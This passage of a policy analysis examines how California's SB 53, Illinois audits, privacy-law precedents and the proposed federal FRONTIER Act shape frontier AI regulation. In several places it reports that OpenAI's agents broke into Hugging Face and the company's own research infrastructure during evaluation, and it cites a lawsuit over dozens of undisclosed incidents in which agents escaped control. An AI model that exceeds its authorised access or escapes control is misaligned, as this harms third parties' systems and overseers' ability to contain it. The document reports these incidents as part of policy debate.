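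Lehane later specified that the reporting rule would require a developer to give prompt written notice to "affected parties" if its model got past another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But Lehane's wording covers notice to the victim and does not mention the state or the public. It also leaves out events inside the developer's own systems, although OpenAI's agents had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

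This was still a request for a stricter law, and it dealt with a real gap. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who often criticises OpenAI, welcomed it because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release. A Business Insider journalist quoted by The Next Web was more cynical, noting that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Both can be right, but the company's motives matter less here than the fact that a developer covered by SB 53 publicly called the law inadequate within eight months of it taking effect.

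California does not appear to have acted on the request, which came in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to amend anything. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes AI bills that Newsom signed on 30 September. It covers workplaces, health care, digital watermarks and gene synthesis, but describes no change to SB 53's reporting rules. The failure is weak evidence of entrenchment, because the legislature has yet to consider the idea in a normal session.

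### What SB 813 and AB 1405 add

On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, on organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. According to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, AB 1405 creates a register and sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Lehane presented SB 813 as a way for California to write the rules for a national system of independent assessment until Congress acts. He also admitted that OpenAI had at first declined to endorse some of the bills it backed that week, and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

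These laws help make audits possible, but they do not appear to restore the audit duty that legislators cut from SB 53 in 2025. California now has rules for auditors but does not require frontier audits. Since Illinois requires these audits but has few rules for auditors, an auditor who met California's standards could do the work in Illinois, which would answer much of TechNet's complaint about missing certification.

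If California and Illinois each adopted the rules that only the other has, harmonization would raise standards. California legislators could take the next step by copying the Illinois audit requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have already supported that requirement, so it would be hard for them to object that copying it creates a patchwork of state laws.

### Suing under older laws

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. He reportedly sued under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither Xinhua nor *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

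Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

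The suit shows that California can also act against a dangerous developer under its older laws, which offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. But a lawsuit four months after the event is a poor substitute for a report within 15 days. If SB 53 had required companies to report each loss of control, the state would not have needed an investigation to learn of the other 50 or so incidents.

SB 53's annual review may not fix this, because it doesn't have to cover which incidents companies must report. Someone will have to introduce a bill. It should be unusually easy to pass one in 2027, because a victim, a leading developer and several safety groups have all publicly supported broader disclosure. If California still doesn't change its definition of a reportable incident, and other states keep copying it, the argument that the first laws become entrenched will be much stronger than it is now.

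## What happened when states copied industry-backed privacy laws

State privacy laws are the closest precedent for reverse federalism, and OpenAI's Lehane has named them as his model. Virginia enacted the industry's preferred version in 2021, and most of the states that followed copied its design. Several states, including Virginia, have since adopted stricter rules, but states still rarely let people sue companies that break these laws.

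### How Virginia got its law

California passed the first broad state privacy law in 2018. Lobbyists for companies including Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft then set out to weaken a privacy bill in Washington State, according to *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), a report by the consumer advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund. The Washington bill failed, but the industry began urging other states to adopt it. In Virginia, an Amazon lobbyist gave the text to the legislator who sponsored it there.

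The Reuters journalists Dastin, Kirkham and Kalra reported in 2021, using confidential Amazon documents, that the company had drafted the Virginia bill and had increased its political donations there tenfold over four years. The digital rights group EFF pointed out at the time that the bill was based on Washington's. Microsoft and Amazon both testified in favour of the Virginia bill. VPAP's *HB2307*, a public record of lobbying on the bill, lists 17 organisations, including Google, JP Morgan Chase and T-Mobile. Lobbyists in Virginia don't have to disclose bill numbers, so there were probably more, and the record doesn't show what each organisation wanted.

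Before Virginia's privacy bill passed, consumer groups argued that it would entrench existing practices. Susan Grant of the Consumer Federation of America said it "cements in place the current system of corporate surveillance", according to the group's *Virginia Legislature, Ignoring Consumer Groups, Steamrolls Bad Privacy Bill toward Enactment* (2021).

### Rules that companies could readily meet

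Nearly all the state laws rely on "notice and choice", according to *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026). A company decides what data to collect and describes this in a privacy notice, and people can opt out of some uses. Virginia's law limits collection to what is "reasonably necessary", but EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund argue that companies could still collect whatever they wanted as long as they disclosed it. SB 53 similarly lets AI developers choose their safeguards.

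In *The State of Privacy*, Johnson (2026) compared 21 state privacy laws for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The attorney general enforces the law in all of these states, though California also has a dedicated privacy agency. The usual maximum penalty is $7,500 per violation. Only California lets individuals sue, and only over data breaches. Every state gives companies some opportunity to fix a violation before they face a penalty, and ten guarantee it. Virginia, for example, gives companies 30 days.

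### How the template spread

Kentucky, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah adopted versions of Virginia's law. In Democratic states, lobbyists switched to promoting Connecticut's 2022 law, which is similar but lets people use a browser setting to opt out automatically. One of its sponsors, Senator Bob Duff, had proposed a stronger bill in 2020 that would have let consumers sue.

The industry mainly argued for "interoperability", which amounts to asking states to harmonize their laws. In January 2024 TechNet, the trade association that later opposed SB 53, told a Minnesota legislator that 12 states had already borrowed from the Virginia and Connecticut laws. It warned that each new concept or changed definition could raise companies' costs.

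Some legislators resented being pushed to copy other states' laws. Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky senator who had proposed a stronger bill, said everyone told him to follow Virginia but "no one could explain why Virginia was the model." Sara Love, who sponsored Maryland's law, said an industry coalition had marked up her whole bill to make it match another state's.

The news organisation The Markup identified 445 lobbyists and firms working for large technology companies and their trade groups in 31 states that considered privacy bills in 2021 and 2022. Issue One's *Data Privacy Report* (2023) describes lobbyists overwhelming small, part-time legislatures with few staff in Alaska and Utah. Legislatures like these might well borrow another state's text even without lobbying, because writing a privacy law takes time and expertise.

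By November 2026, 23 states had comprehensive privacy laws, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), an announcement from the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counted 24, probably because it included Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund say the "vast majority" of the first 19 laws closely follow the industry model, but give no exact number. Johnson's comparison provides a rough check on this claim, since 19 of the 21 states she compared define personal data in essentially the same words.

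### How consumer groups graded the laws

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund score each law's text on criteria such as enforcement, individual rights, limits on manipulative design and the strength of its definitions, according to The Record's *State privacy laws have been crippled by big tech, new report says*. In their first edition, six of 14 laws received an F, according to LexisNexis (2025). In January 2025, nine of 19 did, and no state has received an A.

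| State | Grade in January 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| California | B+ | 69 |
| Maryland | B– | 52 |
| Connecticut | D | 22 |
| Kentucky | F | 14 |
| Nebraska | F | 14 |
| Virginia | F | 11 |
| Indiana | F | 11 |
| Tennessee | F | 6 |
| Utah | F | 6 |
| Iowa | F | 4 |

Three of the six states that copied Virginia's weak privacy law ended up with even less protection, scoring lower than Virginia did.

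The grades largely reflect what the two groups campaign for, including a right to sue and strict limits on data collection. Johnson wants Congress to leave both out of a federal law because she thinks they would lead to baseless lawsuits and hold back new products. A state that took her advice would probably get a poor grade. The grades also don't measure whether companies collect less data in California than in Iowa.

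### States that went further

Maryland's 2024 law departed most clearly from the industry-backed model. It limits how much data companies can collect, bans the sale of sensitive data, and bans targeted advertising to children and teenagers, but it leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Love said the heavy lobbying had backfired by making legislators more determined to pass a meaningful law.

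In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a strong bill with a right to sue, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it and the Senate fell a few votes short of overriding him. In June 2026 the state enacted a law that starts from Connecticut's recently updated text and goes considerably further, according to PYMNTS's *Vermont Privacy Law Raises Compliance Bar, Starting in 2028* (2026). The law covers smaller companies, for instance, and restricts the reuse of sensitive data even when the person consents. Vermont seems to have dropped the general right to sue, since Solove's August overview still lists California as the only state with any such right.

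The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025) counted nine states that also amended their existing privacy laws in 2025. Not every amendment made a law stricter. CCIA's *2025 State Privacy Landscape* (2025) says that many resolved technical ambiguities or clarified what businesses had to do, while others closed loopholes.

The changes that took effect in 2026, or will in 2027, are easier to classify:

- Virginia banned the sale of precise location data, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Consumer Reports, which led a coalition supporting the ban, says legislators approved it unanimously at every stage.
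- Delaware banned most sales of sensitive data over the advertising industry's opposition, as MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reports. The law will also cover companies that handle data on 10,000 consumers, down from 35,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*.
- Connecticut lowered its own threshold from 100,000 consumers to 35,000, according to EWSolutions' *State Privacy Law Compliance* (2026), a consultancy's guide.
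- New Hampshire banned the sale of data on children under 13, according to Valley News' *New Hampshire bans sale of children's data* (2026).
- Maryland broadened its definition of precise location data and restricted certain sales to agencies involved in civil immigration enforcement, according to Venable.

California, Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Oregon have also stopped guaranteeing companies a chance to fix violations before facing a penalty. In some of these states, the original law had scheduled that change. Together, these lists show that at least nine of the 19 states graded in 2025 now have stricter laws than they began with.

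They include eight of the ten states that scored above an F, but only one of the nine that failed, Virginia. Kentucky, Texas and Utah also amended their laws in 2025, and some of those changes may have been improvements. Still, the weakest laws seem to have changed least. This is consistent with entrenchment, but many of the states with weak laws have conservative legislatures that might have wanted a light law anyway.

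More states continue to adopt the template. Of the four that passed laws in 2026, Alabama and Oklahoma guarantee companies time to fix violations and don't let individuals sue. Louisiana's law also follows much of the template, according to Wiley.

Massachusetts may be the first state to depart from the usual approach to enforcement. Its House voted 146 to 0 in June for a bill that would let individuals enforce some provisions, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The Senate has passed its own version. In early December, the ACLU of Massachusetts was still urging legislators to include a right to sue in the final text, on its campaign page *Lawmakers should finish what they started*.

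### What residents gained

The industry's best defence is that residents of these states gained rights they would otherwise lack, because Congress has never passed a general privacy law. Solove lists the most common of these rights. People can find out what data a company holds about them, get a copy, correct it and have it deleted. They can usually opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, and companies generally need their consent to use sensitive data.

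These rights are valuable but take a lot of work to use. Someone who wants their data deleted may have to ask hundreds of companies separately. Senator Ron Wyden says some companies also selectively ignore requests to opt out of data sales, and he has asked state regulators to act together against them (Law360's *Wyden Presses States To Tackle Data Privacy Law Evasion*).

The defence also assumes that the alternative was no law at all. Kentucky's Senate had passed Westerfield's stronger bill before the state settled for Virginia's model. Vermont rejected a weak compromise and eventually got one of the country's strictest laws, but its residents won't benefit until 2028, while Connecticut residents have had a weaker law for years. Whether it was better to wait depends on how much those early rights were worth and how likely a stronger law was.

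### Why copying an AI law is different

The comparison with frontier AI has an important flaw, which Lapowsky identified while reporting on New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act. A privacy law protects the residents of the state that passes it, while a frontier AI law governs the developer. Someone in Alabama cannot use Virginia's law to make a company delete their data, but will be able to use Alabama's own law from May 2027. When a company publishes a safety framework because California requires it, however, people in Alabama can read it too.

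| Provision | What an identical copy adds in another state |
|---|---|
| Right to see and delete personal data | A new right for that state's residents |
| Published AI safety framework and transparency reports | Almost nothing, since the documents are already public |
| Reports of AI safety incidents | Another government agency learns of the incident |
| Penalties for AI developers | Another attorney general can sue |
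| Protection for AI safety whistleblowers | Probably new protection for staff who work in that state |

A second state's law has some value because its attorney general might pursue a case that California's has no time for or prefers to avoid, and because the duties would survive if California repealed its law. States can also work together on enforcement, as privacy regulators do. Vermont's attorney general recently became the twelfth member of a bipartisan group of privacy enforcers, according to Law360's *State Privacy Enforcer Consortium Adds Vermont To Ranks*. But these benefits are much smaller than those of giving millions of people rights they did not have. New York also left out whistleblower protection, the part of SB 53 most likely to have helped people in the state directly.

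Copying SB 53 word for word is therefore harder to defend than copying Virginia's privacy law. Even a weak privacy law gives a state's residents some benefit, but a copy of SB 53 gives them little and provides companies with another example to cite when the next state wants to go further.

A weak AI standard, however, should be harder to entrench by having states copy it. Maryland's privacy law still lets a company collect as much data as before about people in Iowa. But anyone will be able to read the audit summaries that Illinois requires, no matter how many other states have weaker laws, so a single strict state can improve safety practices for the whole country.

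States also have more reason to add something to an AI law, because just copying one achieves so little. Illinois went beyond SB 53 about nine months after Newsom signed it, while Maryland broke with the privacy model three years after Virginia's law. Illinois moved faster partly because OpenAI and Anthropic supported its audits, whereas industry lobbyists fought Maryland's bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to push Illinois to match California and New York, without audits. Lehane said OpenAI was asking states for relatively strong rules, unlike the privacy laws that critics saw as giveaways.

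The privacy precedent is more worrying on enforcement. States have changed which companies and data their privacy laws cover, but have almost never let individuals sue. California, New York and Illinois likewise rely on their attorneys general to enforce AI developers' main safety duties, and that may be the hardest part of their AI laws to change.

Getting states to copy an industry-backed law is unlikely, on its own, to keep the substance of AI rules light. A company that wanted light rules would have to stop every large state from going further, or persuade Congress to override all the states.

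## Whether a federal law would turn the shared minimum into a maximum

Illinois could add audits to California's design because one state's law cannot limit another's, but an act of Congress can limit what every state requires. If Congress adopted the rules the states share and barred states from adding to them, every later improvement would have to come from the federal government. Preemption therefore carries more risk of locking in existing rules than any other harmonization request. But the leading House bill would also require more of developers than any state has so far, so it could raise the standard at first and limit later improvements.

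### Attempts to stop the states without a federal standard

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without putting a federal safety standard in their place. By November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress did not pass it.

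President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up the task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Congress can override one, and so can an agency using power that Congress gave it. Otherwise the government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The privacy group EPIC has fought every federal move towards preemption since that order, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) gives its position in the title.

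The order deterred few states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI.

By then the debate in Washington had turned to a trade in which Congress would pass real safety rules and the states would give up theirs. In the first days of June 2026, Trump signed a separate order on AI security, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law, and Obernolte and Trahan released their House draft.

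### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that Congress use SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the "foundation" for federal legislation, but not as its endpoint. Congress would adopt the states' requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, along with the annual audits that only Illinois requires. It would also make companies secure the weights of unreleased models, whereas SB 53 only makes them describe their security.

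The largest addition is a mandatory evaluation of the most capable models by CAISI before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then recommend changes. It could not block the release, but the developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them, so the public would know if it ignored CAISI's advice. No state requires a similar evaluation.

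The evaluation's weak point is its deadline. If CAISI does not finish in time, even because it lacks staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. Suppose Congress allowed 30 days, CAISI could handle one model at a time, and three developers finished models in the same week. Two of the three models could reach the public without a completed evaluation. OpenAI has a fair reason to want a deadline, since an understaffed agency could otherwise delay a harmless model for months. But under this rule, Congress could make the evaluation optional in practice by underfunding CAISI.

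OpenAI wants Congress, once the federal framework is in place, to preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks." Its blueprint is a little inconsistent about what states could still do. It first says that states can continue as "laboratories of democracy" by developing frontier safety laws, then two pages later limits that role to other subjects. Presumably OpenAI means that the states' work on frontier safety should end when Congress acts.

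OpenAI also writes that a federal law should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law." The phrase appears in a passage about startups and researchers, so it addresses the fear that rules will keep new companies out, not the fear that Congress will freeze today's safety rules. To address the second fear, OpenAI relies on "adaptive institutions" that can update standards as the technology changes.

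A security incident soon showed why updating the rules matters. The June blueprint asks companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and a rule with that wording might well not have required a report. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. If Congress had already enacted the blueprint as written, California could not have granted the request.

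### Preemption before the federal system works

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that Congress could override state laws while the federal system in OpenAI's plan "cannot yet function." The override takes only a single sentence and can take effect immediately, but the rest of the plan depends on methods for measuring severe risks, agreed definitions and a supply of qualified assessors, none of which exists yet.

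The institute has a good precedent for the delay. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident had still not been settled. The institute also notes that CAISI would develop the missing methods together with the companies it measures. It suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, the government might get faster and more independent assessments by running them itself.

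OpenAI's wording partly addresses the objection, because preemption would come after a "comprehensive federal framework" is in place. But "in place" could mean when the president signs the law or when CAISI can carry it out. OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties gradually, so those dates could be years apart. Congress could avoid a gap in regulation by letting each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty begins.

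### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its own federal framework on 10 June. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the company asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The company also wanted Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

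Both companies would therefore accept preemption, but Anthropic asked for more in return. If Congress adopted Anthropic's plan, federal officials could stop a dangerous release, which no state frontier law now allows. Losing the state laws would then matter less, though states could no longer demand better tests or earlier reports.

Much depends on what Anthropic would accept as rigorous. The draft bill it circulated in October, which Hashim criticised as weak, is a reason to doubt that the company would insist on a strict law.

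### The first House draft

Obernolte and Trahan called their draft the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It was 269 pages long and had six sponsors, three from each party, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper found that the draft's sections on frontier models borrow heavily from recent state laws.

The sponsors' own outline, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, shows that the bill borrows California's revenue threshold, duty to follow a published framework and deadlines for reporting incidents. Companies would therefore no longer have had to meet the 72-hour reporting deadline that New York and Illinois chose.

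The draft also went further than the state laws. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), licensed "independent verification organisations" would check twice a year whether each large developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Contractors who reported a violation would have the same protection as employees.

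In return, the draft would have overridden every state or local law "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The override would have extended well beyond laws about catastrophic risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data.

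States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI, but American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned where development ends and deployment begins. That line would be hard to draw for SB 53, which requires a single framework to cover how a company secures a model's weights, uses the model internally and decides whether to release it.

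A safety group quoted by Roll Call said the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July the same six members introduced the frontier section as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte's office said it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Some of the changes made it considerably stricter than the laws it would replace. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, differs from SB 53 in these ways:

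- Companies would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would cover a silent theft of weights and probably the Hugging Face break-in.
- The main duties would apply to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. That would narrow SB 53's gap for companies with rich investors and modest sales.
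- Large developers would need an annual compliance audit. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The assessment would fill the largest gap in the Illinois audit. If one of the largest developers added safeguards only to models that scored above 80% on a biological weapons test, an outside organisation would have to judge whether that threshold was sensible.

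However, the standard for that judgment is loose. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could always argue that a model might speed up medical research, and there is no agreed way to weigh cures against a small chance of a pandemic.

The power to suspend a model is closer to Anthropic's plan than to OpenAI's. It is also narrower than the ban New York dropped, because the Secretary would have to find that the danger was present or impending. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. But a company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

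### Clauses that make a floor or a ceiling

If a bill as demanding as the FRONTIER Act set the maximum that states could require, states would lose little at first. They would lose more if AI changed and the federal rules did not.

| Clause | Closer to a floor if | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of preemption | It overrides only state rules that conflict with federal ones | All state laws aimed at AI model development | State duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting |
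| Expiry date | Preemption ends before the federal duties do | Both end after three years | The sponsors' summary mentions none |
| Power to tighten duties | An agency can require more without a new law | CAISI writes voluntary standards and licenses auditors | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks and reviews them every year |
| Power to change who is covered | An agency can add companies | The sponsors' summary mentions none | The department can only raise the thresholds |
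| Savings clauses (state laws left alone) | They protect state safety laws | General laws, common-law claims, laws on use or deployment | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| State enforcement | States can enforce the federal rules themselves | Attorneys general can seek court orders | Attorneys general who opt in can sue for penalties |

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's, and California's training-data law would probably survive it. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause both as barring "new substantive obligations" and as aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If "new" means duties that states create after Congress acts, Illinois could keep its audits but Massachusetts could not add its outside evaluations. If it means any state duty beyond the federal ones, all three existing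 laws would lose most of their effect. Under either reading, a fourth state could not go beyond the federal requirements.

The clause may also leave some state laws in place. It does not cover whistleblower protection, so California's would probably remain. That matters because the sponsors' summary lists no federal version. A state ban on releasing dangerous models also does not fit neatly under transparency, auditing or incident reporting. But a developer would argue that such a ban interferes with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers, and a court might agree.

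Rulemaking is the best protection against a federal standard becoming outdated, but only if the officials in charge want to update it. In California, only the legislature can change what a framework must contain. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the minimum every year. The same official could also set it low, and would work for an administration that recommended a light federal law in March 2026.

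The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would exempt companies, but only Congress could lower them. But the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold of 10^26 operations.

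An expiry date limits the damage from all these choices, but Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah with his own frontier safety bill, called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was speaking in December about a three-year clause in the FRONTIER Act, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill gives no end date.

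A further drawback of the June draft was that, according to DLA Piper, its federal duties on transparency and audits would have lapsed after three years along with preemption, so Congress would have had to act again to keep them. State laws would generally have become enforceable again at that point, unless the states had repealed them. Companies would then have had a strong reason to lobby for an extension of preemption, and safety advocates would have had to bargain for the federal duties a second time.

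Savings clauses preserve less state power than they seem to. Both versions of the House proposal would probably have allowed California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, because the suit relies on general laws. But a state cannot use general laws to require an annual audit or a report within 15 days. Although it could still sue after something went wrong, it would lose most of its ability to learn about problems earlier.

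### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December. The House referred it to two committees the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

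If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

Speakers at a Washington panel on 1 December still disagreed widely over preemption. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that companies needed a harmonized national approach. He warned that inconsistent rules could drive smaller services out of some states. His main examples were online age checks and conflicting definitions of AI products. These are real problems, but they have little to do with frontier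 safety laws, which mostly exempt small companies.

Alan Butler of EPIC proposed a way to set a national standard without making it a maximum. Keith reports that Butler told the panel Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, then rely on ordinary conflict preemption to resolve any direct clashes. Under that doctrine, federal law generally overrides a state law only if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A state's 72-hour reporting deadline would usually remain in force alongside a 15-day federal one, since a company can meet both.

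Fiefia wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines, a division surprisingly close to OpenAI's. Yet he plans to bring back his own bill on safety protocols and incident reports, which he withdrew earlier in 2026. Presumably he doesn't expect Congress to act soon.

### How to tell a floor from a ceiling in a final law

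If a federal law still let states require the Massachusetts evaluations, it would set a minimum on the issue that currently divides the companies. If it didn't, the next step would be to compare its duties with the strictest state law in force when it passed, including that law's definition of an incident and its deadlines.

A federal maximum that starts high can still become a weak standard, so the Commerce Department's record over the following two or three years would matter as much as the law's text. If the department raised the minimum requirements for frameworks after a serious incident, that would be good evidence that the standard had not become entrenched. If it only raised the thresholds and exempted more companies, critics of preemption would have been right.

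The companies could settle part of the argument sooner by how they lobby on the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts evaluations partly because it preferred that the federal government require technical assessments, and the Act would require them of the largest developers. If OpenAI now lobbied to remove that requirement, its opposition in Massachusetts would look like an objection to outside assessment in general.

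OpenAI wants developers to be free to release a model when CAISI misses its deadline. As a fair bargain, Congress could let states enforce their own safety laws whenever the federal agency misses a deadline for its rules. This would also test whether both companies mainly want to avoid duplicate work, because a developer with that aim could accept state rules that apply only where the federal ones are late.
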